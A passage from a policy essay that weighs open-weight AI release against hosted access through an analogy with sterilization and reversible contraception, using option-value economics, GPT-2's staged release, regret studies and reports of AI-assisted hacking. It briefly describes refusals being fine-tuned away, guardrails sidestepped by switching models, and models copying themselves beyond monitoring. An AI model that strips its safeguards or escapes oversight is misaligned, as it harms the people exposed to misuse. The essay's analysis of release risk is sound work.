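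Z.AI presented the release as a gift to defenders, but there is fairly good evidence for a reversible substitute. On launch day, two weeks before it published the weights, the company opened a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, and offered to scan other projects for their maintainers. Neither service required releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. Anthropic had gone further in April, when it gave access to its Mythos Preview model only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing, and kept the weights throughout. Fasano and colleagues report that those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, although finding a flaw does not fix it.

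Defenders outside a restricted-access programme can be worse off. Axios reports that when Hugging Face investigated a break-in involving OpenAI's models, guardrails on leading American models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2, Z.AI's previous open-weight model. An attacker with open weights faces no such refusals. Restricted access can therefore help the organisations a developer selects defend themselves but serve others badly, unless the developer can vet newcomers quickly in an emergency.

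### The staged path that Thinking Machines proposed

On 31 July, two weeks before Z.AI's announcement, the American company Thinking Machines Lab published *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), which proposes a way to make each step conditional. It starts from two questions. The first is whether the model is safe, including what it can do if someone removes the guardrails. The second is whether the people and organisations around it are ready, for instance whether companies can patch their systems early or catch an attack in progress.

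The company suggests monitored access through a programming interface, hosted fine-tuning and vetting defenders as possible stages. At each stage the developer should choose the most open option that the evidence supports, and use what it learns to decide the next one. If defences improve, a model that is too risky to publish now may be safe enough to publish later, even if the model itself is the same.

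If the evidence is bad or missing, access stays at its current level under the Thinking Machines plan, whereas under a fixed two-week delay the weights are released anyway. Similarly, a patient can use an IUD for a few years and have surgery only if she still wants it. The IUD protects her from pregnancy in the meantime.

Defenders are less protected while they wait. Thinking Machines acknowledges that defenders need to work with capable models to build defences, but that every expansion of access also admits more people who might misuse the model. It adds that the stages must move quickly, or what defenders learn will be out of date. Moving quickly will sometimes leave less time to gather evidence, and a developer under commercial pressure has a reason to settle for less.

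The company had also not yet tested its plan in the hard case, where customers badly want to download a developer's model and the evidence does not yet support letting them. It had recently published the weights of its own models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, after evaluating them, but it said they were not the most capable at the frontier. The most open option is relatively easy to justify for such models.

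### When permanence is the benefit

Some patients choose sterilization because nobody can later take it away from them. For these patients, an IUD that works just as well is still a worse method, because they may need a clinic, an insurer and a permissive law to replace it. No reversible method can do the same job for them.

American patients had new grounds for this worry after June 2022, when the Supreme Court overturned the constitutional right to abortion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. The ruling did not restrict contraception, but some people feared contraception might be restricted next. *Changes in Permanent Contraception Procedures Among Young Adults Following the Dobbs Decision* (Ellison, Brown-Podgorski and Morgan, 2024) examined medical records of patients aged 18 to 30, mostly from academic medical centres. Among women, the monthly rate of tubal sterilizations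 jumped by 58 per 100,000 patients and then rose faster than before. Among men, the monthly rate of vasectomies jumped by 27 per 100,000, with no significant change in the trend afterwards.

The jump was twice as large for women in absolute terms, but men started from a much lower rate. Projecting the earlier trends to May 2022 gives rates of about 240 for women and 50 for men, so the rate rose by roughly a quarter for women and roughly half for men.

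Other studies also found increases in sterilization. *Changes in tubal permanent contraception rates in South Carolina* estimates that there were about 240 additional tubal sterilizations in the second half of 2022 and reports that the rise continued, although rates in some other states returned to their earlier level. The review *Public health and clinical implications of Dobbs v. Jackson* includes a study of billing records in which monthly vasectomies more than doubled between the summers of 2021 and 2022.

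None of these figures shows how many patients wanted permanence for its own sake. Where abortion is illegal, an unplanned pregnancy has worse consequences, so people have more reason to choose highly effective contraception, reversible or not. Many seem to have done so. *Changes in Reproductive Health Information-Seeking Behaviors After the Dobbs Decision* reports that Planned Parenthood's appointments for IUDs rose by 30% in the first month after the ruling. Ellison and colleagues suggest that the ruling may also have created urgency among people who already wanted sterilization. Fear of losing access to contraception is a plausible part of the explanation, but nobody has measured how large a part.

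Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 showed AI users more directly that a company can withdraw access to a model and later restore it. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the company as saying it was recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 on 1 July, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

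The service was somewhat different when it returned. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes new guardrails that passed some cybersecurity questions to a weaker model. Some users complained that the model now blocked basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks. A hospital or laboratory that had built its work around the June version could not have kept using that version.

Fortune (2026) reports that the shutdown confirmed European fears of an American "kill switch" and revived calls for AI that countries control themselves. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the shutdown a further step towards making such cut-offs normal. Chinese developers saw an opportunity in the shutdown. The next day, Z.AI's founder, Jie Tang, declared GLM-5.2 "fully open". The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) interpreted this as a promise of supply that no one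 can revoke, but noted that the weights were not yet available. Niels Provos, a former head of security teams at Google, told Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window* that the American restrictions were pushing companies towards Chinese open-weight models.

Open weights protect even users who cannot afford the hardware to run a model themselves, because several companies in different countries can host it. If one company withdraws the model, its customers can switch to another host. A single developer's promise to keep a model available gives less assurance, because a government can order the developer to break it.

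So the objection is right that hosted access does not do everything open weights do, but it does not follow that a developer should publish. A woman who has her tubes removed protects her own future from interference without giving strangers a dangerous tool. A developer who publishes a model gives hospitals permanent access that governments cannot take away, but also gives criminals the same access.

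Many users can also get most of this security from a less capable model. Anthropic's weaker models stayed online during the June shutdown, but they too depended on one company and one government. An older open-weight model does not, and an organisation could keep a copy ready in case its main service disappears. The older model would do some tasks worse, which may be acceptable for a hospital that needs to keep writing up medical notes but may not be for a security team facing attackers with the newest tools. That team has the strongest claim to frontier weights, although those weights would also be the most dangerous to publish.

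## Work out what waiting is worth

A developer that hosts a model for a while before publishing its weights loses some benefits, and so does a patient who uses an IUD when she would rather have surgery. In return, both can learn more before doing something permanent. Economists call the value of that chance to learn "option value" and have a formula for it.

### From wilderness to factories

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) developed the idea for decisions about natural land, and the economist Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) reduces the problem to two periods. Land developed in the first period stays developed in the second, but an owner who preserves it can choose again in the second period, knowing by then which use is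 worth more.

An owner who expected to learn nothing would compare the average later benefit of developed land (D) with that of preserved land (P) and choose the larger. An owner who learns first can choose whichever turns out larger in fact. Option value is the difference between the two results, where E stands for an average weighted by probability:

Option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

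This value is never negative, because someone who has learned more can still make the choice they would have made before. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. According to the OECD, it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) applies the same reasoning to a firm that can spend $800 on a factory that would make one widget a year forever at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10%, building today has an expected net value of $300. Business schools usually teach that a firm should invest whenever the expected net value is above zero. But if the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, the opportunity is worth $386 today, so the firm should wait even though it loses a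 year of sales.

The central rule of Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty* is that the value of an irreversible investment must exceed its cost by at least the value of the option to wait, which investing destroys. Pindyck models a project whose value fluctuates continuously, with an interest rate of 4% and a yearly loss from waiting equal to 4% of the project's value. If the project's value typically moves by 20% a year, the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. At 30% a year, the threshold is about 2.8 times the cost. Greater uncertainty therefore raises the threshold, even for a firm that does not mind risk.

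### The calculation for a model release

Suppose a developer is choosing between releasing a model's weights and offering hosted access over two periods. Open weights bring benefits of 10 per period and hosted access brings 6. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case releasing the weights in either period causes a one-time loss of L. Hosted access causes no such loss, and waiting one period reveals whether the model is dangerous. The numbers are invented, and the benefits and losses include those to people other than the developer.

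| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Publish now | 20 − 0.1L |
| Host in both periods | 12 |
| Host for one period, then publish only if the model is safe | 6 + (0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × 6) = 15.6 |

If the developer must choose between publishing now and never publishing, it should publish if L is no more than 80. If it can also wait, it should publish now only if L is no more than 44. When L is between 44 and 80, a developer that ignores the option to wait will publish too early. The difference between the two limits is how much irreversibility justifies raising the bar in this example.

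A developer that hosts the model in both periods gets 12, and one that hosts it while learning gets 15.6, so the information is worth 3.6. Each extra unit of L reduces the value of publishing now by 0.1, so L must be 36 units lower, at 44 instead of 80, for publishing now to match hosting while learning.

Economists measure option value in two ways, which can give different answers. If L is 60, publishing now is worth 14 and waiting is worth 15.6. Dixit and Pindyck's measure is the difference, 1.6, which is the figure a developer needs when deciding whether to wait. Arrow and Fisher's measure is 3.6, which is what learning is worth to a developer that has already decided to hold back. In this example the two measures agree only when L is at least 80. Fisher describes them as equivalent, but the proof subtracts only the values of plans that hold back in the first period. *On option values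 in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes the value of learning from the net value of preserving something in order to learn.

The example also assumes that waiting reveals every dangerous model, but no real test catches them all. If waiting instead reveals a share s of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm, publishing now is best only while L is below both 4 + 40/s and 80.

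| Share of dangerous models that waiting exposes | Largest loss at which publishing now is best |
|---|---|
| 100% | 44 |
| 80% | 54 |
| 60% | about 71 |
| 50% | 80 |

Waiting must expose about 53% of dangerous models before it changes the decision. At 50%, the limit is the same as if the developer could not wait. False alarms would raise the 53% threshold, because they keep safe models from people who would benefit from them.

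If the possible loss, L, is very large, passing an imperfect test may not justify publishing a model. If the test catches 90% of dangerous models, publishing a model that passes is better than continuing to host it only if L is below about 364. If the test catches 99%, the limit is about 3,600. Above the limit, the developer should keep hosting the model even after it passes, because the few dangerous models that pass could do more harm than all the safe ones do good. A developer that waits for more evidence therefore still has to decide how reliable that evidence must be.

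The answer also depends on how good the reversible option is. If hosted access brought 9 a period instead of 6, the developer should publish now only if L were no more than 11. If it brought 3, the limit would be 77. A security team that needs to run a model offline may get little from hosted access, so it loses more from delay than a user who only wants help with coding.

### When irreversibility is no reason to wait

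Waiting has no option value if nothing the decider could learn would change the decision. A delay with a fixed end date, like Z.AI's for GLM-5.3, has none if the company would publish the weights regardless of what its tests found.

The decision-maker may also be unable to learn some things without acting. A developer can run many tests on its own servers, but it cannot observe everything that thousands of outsiders will do with fine-tuned copies. Waiting will not provide that kind of information. A small release, such as one of a weaker version of the model, might provide it, if losing control of that version would be safe.

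A more technical exception concerns decisions about how much to do. Arrow and Fisher's result holds when the choice is all or nothing, as it is for publishing one set of weights, but a developer with several sizes of a model can also choose how much to release. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) studies such choices and gives a condition for predicting whether expecting better information later should make the first step smaller or larger.

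*Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) discusses an example from Epstein in which a firm must buy machines before it learns the price of its product but can hire workers afterwards. If workers cannot easily replace machines, the prospect of learning the price can lead the firm to buy more machines at the start, even though the purchase is irreversible, because having them lets it respond if the price turns out to be high.

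Narain and colleagues reply that this does not contradict the general result, because the most flexible first step is not always the smallest one. They accept that real exceptions exist but consider them special and probably unimportant in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* identifies one, which occurs when a decision-maker is very unwilling to trade benefits now for benefits later.

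For AI, the machines might correspond to a smaller open model that lets outside researchers build tools and gain experience before a more capable one appears. That could justify releasing the smaller model early, but not publishing the most capable version first, because the developer would then have no release decision left for that experience to improve.

### What OpenAI learned by holding back GPT-2

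OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model wrote unusually coherent text for its time, and the company worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and abusive posts. OpenAI had trained the model in four sizes and published them from smallest to largest.

| Date in 2019 | Size published (number of weights) |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
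| November | 1.5 billion |

*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis based partly on interviews with AI researchers, reports that OpenAI did not call this a staged release until May. A senior employee told Shevlane that the decision was also symbolic, and that the company wanted the habit of publishing everything to change before models became dangerous enough for the habit to matter.

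*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the delay as time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. Preparation and adaptation reduce the harm itself, so waiting can be worthwhile even if the developer learns nothing. In the example above, if one period of preparation removed 80% of the loss, publishing now would be best only for losses up to 50.

OpenAI did learn something about misuse. Its staff consulted security experts and monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that they found people discussing misuse but no direct misuse on public forums. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and those taking part showed little technical understanding. OpenAI concluded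 that less skilled people were a less immediate threat than it had thought.

Four outside research groups studied the model under agreements with OpenAI. Researchers at Cornell University picked the most readable fake news stories the model had written and asked people to judge them. About 66% found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible, compared with around 75% for the two larger versions, about the same as for real *New York Times* articles. Later work at Cornell found that going from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters increased credibility less than going from 355 million to 774 million. This was useful to know before the final release because the 774-million version was already public.

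Other findings were less reassuring. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing and found that it could produce text consistent with each ideology. An existing detector missed most of the text from the fine-tuned versions. OpenAI built a better detector, which was about 95% accurate on text from the largest model. But Solaiman and colleagues drew no strong conclusions from this result, because detection studies often assumed that the opponent had limited means of evasion.

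OpenAI proceeded with every planned release, so GPT-2 is weak evidence that waiting changes decisions. It is even weaker evidence that monitoring would expose a dangerous model, because OpenAI saw little misuse and its methods were never tested on such a model. Solaiman and colleagues also acknowledge that states and other skilled groups are hard to observe. If such groups would cause most of the harm, nine months of watching public forums could easily expose less than the 53% required to justify waiting in the example.

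The company also had limited capacity to learn. The same senior employee told Shevlane that a colleague had warned in April 2019 that they were "nowhere near where we need to be" on research to support the decisions. More outside researchers could have helped. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* recommends letting a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that auditors don't have to fear losing it if they publish unflattering results.

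OpenAI's decision in 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because the company did change its plans based on what it learned. Astra was a hosted model, but a developer could test a model the same way before publishing its weights.

### How others shortened the delay

OpenAI could not control how long its delay would be useful, because other people were building similar models. In late May 2019, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a model built to write fake news so they could study how to detect it. They published the training code and smaller versions, and gave the largest to researchers who asked by email.

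In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the largest GPT-2 and planned to publish it. OpenAI's staff explained their worries to him but did not fully convince him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make advanced AI safe, then argued that GPT-2 mattered less than establishing a norm of caution for later models. Leahy changed his mind and kept the weights private. His version turned out to be much weaker than the original.

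On 22 August, two graduate students at Brown University released a model with 1.5 billion weights that performed roughly as well as the largest GPT-2, and in September the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model. Shevlane estimates that a malicious person had to wait about four to seven months to download something comparable to the largest GPT-2. Holding back the original therefore prevented little misuse during roughly the last ten weeks of OpenAI's nine-month delay.

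Shevlane puts the computing cost of reproducing GPT-2 at about $25,000 to $50,000. The replicators did not have to pay this, because Google gave them free time on its chips. One of the Brown students thought Google wanted more published research that used those chips.

OpenAI's restrictions also encouraged some of the copying. The Grover team started its own project after finding OpenAI's access too limited for its research. The Brown students had also wanted to study GPT-2 and could not get the model. Giving more researchers supervised access might have delayed public copies longer, but each added partner would have made a leak more likely.

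Releasing GPT-2 in stages made the larger versions harder to keep secret. Solaiman and colleagues explain that once OpenAI had described the model and published the smallest version, motivated people could reproduce the larger ones. OpenAI also had trouble finding out how far other groups had got. A developer that knows exactly what it hopes to learn can still misjudge the value of waiting, because it does not know how much time it has before others catch up.

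Students could not cheaply reproduce a leading model today, but well-funded competitors can, and they may not announce their progress either.

### Delay can cause permanent losses too

Bernanke (1980) states in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it would cost more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting. Some of the losses from waiting are also irreversible.

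The clearest example in medicine of harm from waiting is an unintended pregnancy while a woman waits for sterilization, including during a mandatory waiting period. The risk depends on which reversible contraceptive she uses in the meantime. Waiting a year adds little risk for a woman who tolerates a hormonal IUD well, but it may add a lot for a woman who cannot use one.

Opportunities can also expire. Pindyck mentions patents and mineral leases that are about to run out, which leave a firm little time to learn before it loses the chance to invest. A patient who expects to lose her insurance or fears that the law will change is in a similar position. If she waits, she may lose access to the operation, so waiting does not keep both of her choices open.

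For a developer, the corresponding worry is that customers will build their products around a competitor's model and not come back. Suppose that failing to publish in the first period causes a permanent loss of K. Publishing now is then better as long as L is below 44 + 10K. If L is 60, waiting is better by only 1.6 before counting this loss, so a K above 1.6 makes it better to publish now.

K depends on whose losses the decision-maker counts. Customers who switch to a competitor still have a model, so the competitor gains much of what the developer loses. Society loses only to the extent that the other model is worse or more dangerous. Most of the harm from misuse, however, would fall on people outside the company. A developer that counts its lost customers in full but only part of the harm to strangers will publish the weights earlier than it should. A patient has less of this conflict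 because she bears most of the consequences of both waiting and surgery.

Delay can also cause the public permanent losses. If defenders cannot use a capable model in time, criminals may steal medical records that nobody can make private again. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), argues that regulators should be willing to pay extra to keep their options open while they learn about an irreversible harm. But he also warns that precautions can cause irreversible losses, so regulators need to look for such losses both with and without the precaution.

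The losses from delay are at least easier to limit, because a developer can cut them short by publishing.

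## Estimate the chance of regret and when it would show

The value of waiting depends partly on how likely the permanent choice is to turn out wrong. The worked example above assumed a 10% chance that a model was dangerous. Doctors have data on the chance of regret because researchers have asked thousands of sterilized women about it. Estimates range from about 1% to 40%, depending on whom the researchers studied and what they counted.

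### Regret among 11,232 women

The best evidence comes from the US Collaborative Review of Sterilization, which followed 11,232 women for up to 14 years after tubal surgery. The women were 18 to 44 years old when they had the surgery, between 1978 and 1987. *Poststerilization regret* (Hillis, Marchbanks and colleagues, 1999) estimated the probability that a woman would express regret in a follow-up interview within 14 years at 20.3% if she was 30 or younger at the time of surgery and 5.9% if she was older.

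Among the younger women, the probability also varied with how recently they had given birth.

| Time between the birth of the youngest child and sterilization | Probability of regret within 14 years |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 year | 22.3% |
| 2–3 years | 16.2% |
| 4–7 years | 11.3% |
| 8 years or more | 8.3% |
| Never gave birth | 6.3% |

So a young woman who had never given birth was about as unlikely to express regret as a woman over 30. Childless women who got the operation around 1980 may have been unusually sure of their decision, and regret might be more common if doctors sterilized more childless women.

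Chiang and colleagues found the opposite in national surveys from 2006 to 2019, where childless women were far more likely than mothers to want a reversal. But fewer than 1% of the 3,344 sterilized women they analysed were childless, or about 30 people, so the older study is the better guide on this point.

Regret took years to appear. *Regret after decision to have a tubal sterilization* (1985), an early report on 5,022 women from the same study, found that 2.0% regretted the operation after one year and 2.7% after two. The figure for the whole study eventually reached about 13%, so a two-year follow-up would have captured roughly a fifth of the regret eventually reported.

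### How definitions change the figures

Schmidt (2000), in *Requesting information about and obtaining reversal after tubal sterilization*, studied the same 11,232 women but counted those who requested information about reversal and those who obtained it. Danvers and Evans (2022), in *Risk of Sterilization Regret and Age*, used national surveys from 2015 to 2019 and counted women who had undergone a reversal or definitely wanted one. Chiang and colleagues also counted women who probably wanted one. The physician Rebecca Allen reviewed a Canadian survey that was advertised on social media and included direct questions about regret.

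| What counts as regret | Share of sterilized women | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for information about reversal within 14 years | 14.3% | Schmidt |
| Obtained a reversal within 14 years | 1.1% | Schmidt |
| Had a reversal or definitely wants one | 10.2% | Danvers and Evans |
| Definitely or probably wants a reversal, 2022–2023 | 21.3% | Chiang and colleagues |
| Agrees with "I regret the choice that was made" | 15.9% | Allen |

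Counting completed reversals greatly underestimates regret, because reversal is expensive and often fails. *Age and Risk of Sterilization Regret* (2022), a commentary on Danvers and Evans, says the national survey asks whether a woman would want a reversal if it were safe. Counting those answers may overestimate regret, because a woman can say yes without paying for the operation or going through it.

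Estimates of regret also depend on how a study handles missing answers. Danvers and Evans report regret of 10.2% for 2015 to 2019, but Chiang and colleagues found that 16.6% of women definitely wanted a reversal in the first of those two survey waves and 11.2% in the second. Chiang and colleagues left out nearly one in five women because they had no usable answer. Danvers and Evans excluded only 86 of 1,635 sterilized women, so they probably counted many women without a usable answer as having no regret.

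A woman can also want her fertility back without thinking she chose wrongly. She may have been right to choose sterilization at 28 and still want a child with a new partner at 36. *Desire for Sterilization Reversal* (2025) found that about a quarter of women sterilized in the previous five years wanted a reversal. In an older study, only 7% said within five years that sterilization had been a bad choice. The studies took place decades apart, but the wording of the question probably explains part of the difference.

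Danvers and Evans found that regret rose until about age 35 and then declined until 45. The commentary contrasts this with the older study by Hillis and colleagues, where regret kept rising, and suggests that women sterilized around 1980 may have known too little about the operation's permanence. The studies also counted regret differently, which explains part of the contrast more simply. Hillis and colleagues counted every woman who ever expressed regret, even if she later changed her mind, so their total could never fall. Danvers and Evans mostly recorded what women wanted on the day of the interview.

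### Regret after vasectomy

The 7% figure comes from a study that also followed 525 women whose husbands had a vasectomy. The Guttmacher Institute's *Five Years After Their Own or Their Husband's Sterilization, Few Women Regret the Decision* (2002) reports that 6% of these wives regretted the choice within five years. The difference from 7% is not statistically significant. The researchers did not ask the men about regret, but about 1% of the husbands requested a reversal, and fewer than 1% obtained one.

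The French study *A few minutes of surgery for a lifetime of regret?* (2026) asked 274 men and found regret in six (2.2%), four of whom had changed partners. The median follow-up was 38 months, which is short given how slowly regret appeared among women. Vieiralves (2021), in *Editorial Comment*, writes that 2% to 6% of men reverse a vasectomy over a longer period, usually because of a new relationship.

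Childless men may be no more likely to change their minds. The Cleveland Clinic's *Study finds that childless men who received a vasectomy are unlikely to change their minds in the future* reports that none of 53 such men sought advice on restoring their fertility over an average of about six years. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because even if the true rate were 5%, there would be about a 7% chance that none of the 53 would seek advice.

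### What an age limit gets wrong

Age helps predict regret. *Regret following female sterilization at a young age* (2006), a review of 19 articles, found that women sterilized at 30 or younger were about twice as likely as older women to express regret and about eight times as likely to have a reversal or an evaluation for IVF. Schmidt found that 40.4% of women sterilized between 18 and 24 later asked about reversal. A doctor therefore has good reason to discuss the risk of regret with a 22-year-old considering sterilization.

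A ban is much harder to justify. If doctors had refused everyone aged 30 or younger in the study by Hillis and colleagues, they would have turned away about four women who never expressed regret for each one who did. Some of those four might have regretted being refused, but a study of sterilized women cannot measure that regret.

ACOG's old formula, which multiplied a woman's age by her number of children, was wrong in a different way. A childless woman scored zero at any age, yet among the younger women in the study, those without children were the least likely to regret sterilization. A 30-year-old with four children passed even if she had just given birth, although regret was most common among women sterilized soon after a birth.

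Regret is also linked to a woman's relationship and how she reached her decision, which a doctor can ask about before surgery but can't infer from her age. The Guttmacher Institute reports that regret was two to three times as likely among women who had described conflict in their relationship before surgery, and 2.7 times as likely if the partner had favoured sterilization more strongly than the woman had. In the Canadian survey, regret was higher among people who said that a partner or doctor had mainly made the decision.

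Doctors cannot screen for some causes of regret. *Sterilization, Infecundity, and Reproductive Autonomy in Rural, Suburban, and Urban America* cites research linking the desire for reversal to events that people generally cannot foresee, such as the end of one relationship and the start of another. Danvers and Evans therefore recommend telling patients that their wishes may change unpredictably, but conclude that age alone must not prevent sterilization. ACOG now also advises doctors against thresholds based on age or number of children.

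A rule for releasing weights that considered only model size would have similar faults. Size is easy to measure and gives some indication of ability, but it would not show that Z.AI had trained GLM-5.3 to find software vulnerabilities. One advantage of size over test scores is that better tools cannot change it after release.

### What regret would mean for a release

Nobody seems to have followed a defined group of published models for years and recorded the harm they caused. A developer therefore has no figure like the 20.3% or 5.9% that a doctor can quote, and would have to decide what to count before producing one.

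The developer's own opinion most closely matches what the medical studies measure, but it is a poor guide because most of the harm from misuse falls on other people.

Attempts to withdraw a model, like requests for sterilization reversal, are easier to count than regret itself. Among the cases described earlier, Microsoft's withdrawal of VibeVoice comes closest to regret, because the company gave misuse as its reason. A low number of withdrawals would not prove that developers have few regrets, because a company that knows it cannot recall its weights has little reason to try.

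For a release decision, the most useful measure is the harm the release added, which requires an estimate of what attackers would have used instead. Even added harm does not prove that the developer's decision was unreasonable at the time, just as a later wish for children does not prove that a patient chose badly.

### Misuse so far

The strongest recent evidence concerns hacking. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets AI models carry out hacking tasks with little human direction. Developers originally designed these tools for security teams that test defences by attacking them. The most prominent, Artex, was reportedly used in an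 attack on the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

The NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to the wide availability of such frameworks, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Those resellers sell unauthorised access to hosted models. Open weights are therefore part of the problem, but some attackers used models that a developer still controlled. Martin does not report the two separately, so the rise cannot be used to estimate the harm from open weights.

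The agency also found that the weaknesses attackers exploited were not new, and thought good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The frameworks work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. This matters most to organisations with poor security, which attackers might once have overlooked for years.

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that open-weight models were speeding up the work of expert attackers and helping researchers find flaws. But its example of a single hacker who broke into at least 14 companies involved Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Both are hosted models, so serious misuse can occur even when a developer keeps its weights private.

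News of misuse can also arrive late. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, wrote on 3 November that experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the number of vulnerabilities companies were finding. Three weeks later, the NCSC described a rise in AI-assisted attacks that had begun in September. The two statements may concern different kinds of attack, but a developer that had published a model in August and looked for harm in October could easily have concluded too early that there was none.

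Even a long record without harm is weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. Suppose a published model has a 1% chance each year of enabling a mass-casualty attack. There is about a 90% chance that it will enable no such attack in the first ten years, and the developer would probably feel that its decision had been right. Doctors can learn how common regret is from a few thousand patients, but nobody can safely learn how common such attacks are by waiting for them.

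### What later tools add to old weights

Patients can come to regret sterilization because their lives change while the effect of the operation stays the same. Published weights also stay the same, but people keep finding new ways to use them.

In March 2024, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warned the US government that new prompting methods, fine-tuning and scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and organises its work) can expand a model's abilities in ways that are hard to predict (MIRI, 2024). A model that seemed harmless at release could therefore become unacceptably risky later. MIRI did not think the AI systems of the time could cause a catastrophe, but it wanted to set a precedent for more capable ones.

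Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta published in July 2024, shows how this can happen. In February 2025, other researchers released s1, a set of about a thousand examples of step-by-step reasoning. Anyone with a copy of the Llama weights could then cheaply fine-tune the model to reason at length before answering, using material that did not exist when Meta made its decision. Better general reasoning is not dangerous in itself, but dangerous skills could be added in the same way.

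Hacking tools may already have had this effect. In July 2026, Willison (2026) quoted the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who believed that an open-weight model from 2025 could break into most networks if someone built the right software around it. This was an expert's opinion, not an experimental result. The NCSC's findings make it more plausible, because the agency credited the frameworks with "an uplift in capability", but they do not show how much any particular old model gained.

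After publishing weights, a developer can retest them when a new technique appears but cannot change or recall the copies other people hold. An estimate of the chance of regret made at release therefore has to include improvements nobody has invented yet, which no one can reliably estimate.

### Whether the danger fades

Some people worry less about old releases because newer models soon overtake them. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two leading open-weight models of 2026, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

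So if the developer of one of those closed models had published its weights on launch day, attackers would have had a head start of about four to seven months. After that, they could have used another open model. The attacks might well continue, but the first release would contribute less and less to them.

The opposing view is also right that a dangerous ability stays in the weights for good and the developer cannot patch it. A model does not get worse at a task because a better model exists, and later tools may improve it. How quickly the danger fades depends on whether the targets become harder to attack and whether others publish something equivalent.

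The danger falls fastest for attacks on well-maintained software. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that AI was helping companies find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand in a month. Once defenders have used a better model to find and fix a program's flaws, attackers with an older model will have fewer left to exploit.

This is little help to an organisation that does not install the repairs. An old model can keep finding forgotten passwords and unprotected systems for as long as they exist. David Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. Attackers with a head start of a few months could therefore do a lot of damage, even if the release hardly matters two years later.

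Voice fraud probably fades more slowly. A cloned voice only has to convince the person who answers the phone, and people don't get better at detecting fakes each time a new model comes out. Banks can stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, but families are harder to protect.

The view that the danger is permanent is strongest for biological weapons. If a model can guide an unskilled person through the difficult steps of making one, it will still be able to in ten years, and the human body can't be patched like software. Better vaccines and stricter checks on orders for genetic material would reduce the danger, but they take time to put in place.

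Loss of control is the hardest case to judge. MIRI worries about models that could copy themselves to places where nobody monitors them. An old model that did this might face much stronger defences run by newer models. But its owner might be careless and might have given it tools that its developer never tested. There is no track record for estimating whether the defences would outweigh these risks.

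The total harm from a release depends on how long the effect lasts as well as how large it is each month. If a release adds 10 units of expected harm a month through hacking and another open model replaces it after six months, the total is 60. If it adds one unit a month through biological risk and nothing replaces it for ten years, the total is 120. The possible loss L in the earlier example would have to include all of that later harm, not only the harm in the first year.

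The second total depends on what other developers do. A careless release does the most lasting harm if no one else releases a comparable model, because its weights then remain the easiest source for the full ten years. If a competitor publishes a model with the same biological ability a year later, the first release adds 12 units instead of 120.

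## Test the weights as others could change them

A doctor can estimate a woman's risk of regret from her age, her relationship and how she reached her decision, but cannot test for it. Trying an IUD first shows her how well she tolerates the device, not whether she will want a child in ten years. Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can come closer to a test by changing a copy as an attacker might and measuring what the altered copy can do. Sterilization counselling has no equivalent, so medical practice offers no guide to how thorough the test should be.

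Tests of an unaltered model can badly understate what it could do once others change its weights. OpenAI tested gpt-oss, the open-weight model it published in August 2025, on detailed questions about creating biological threats. The version meant for the public scored zero because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained a copy to stop refusing and to do better at biology, and that copy beat the company's rough estimate of how human experts would score.

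### Which protections survive a download

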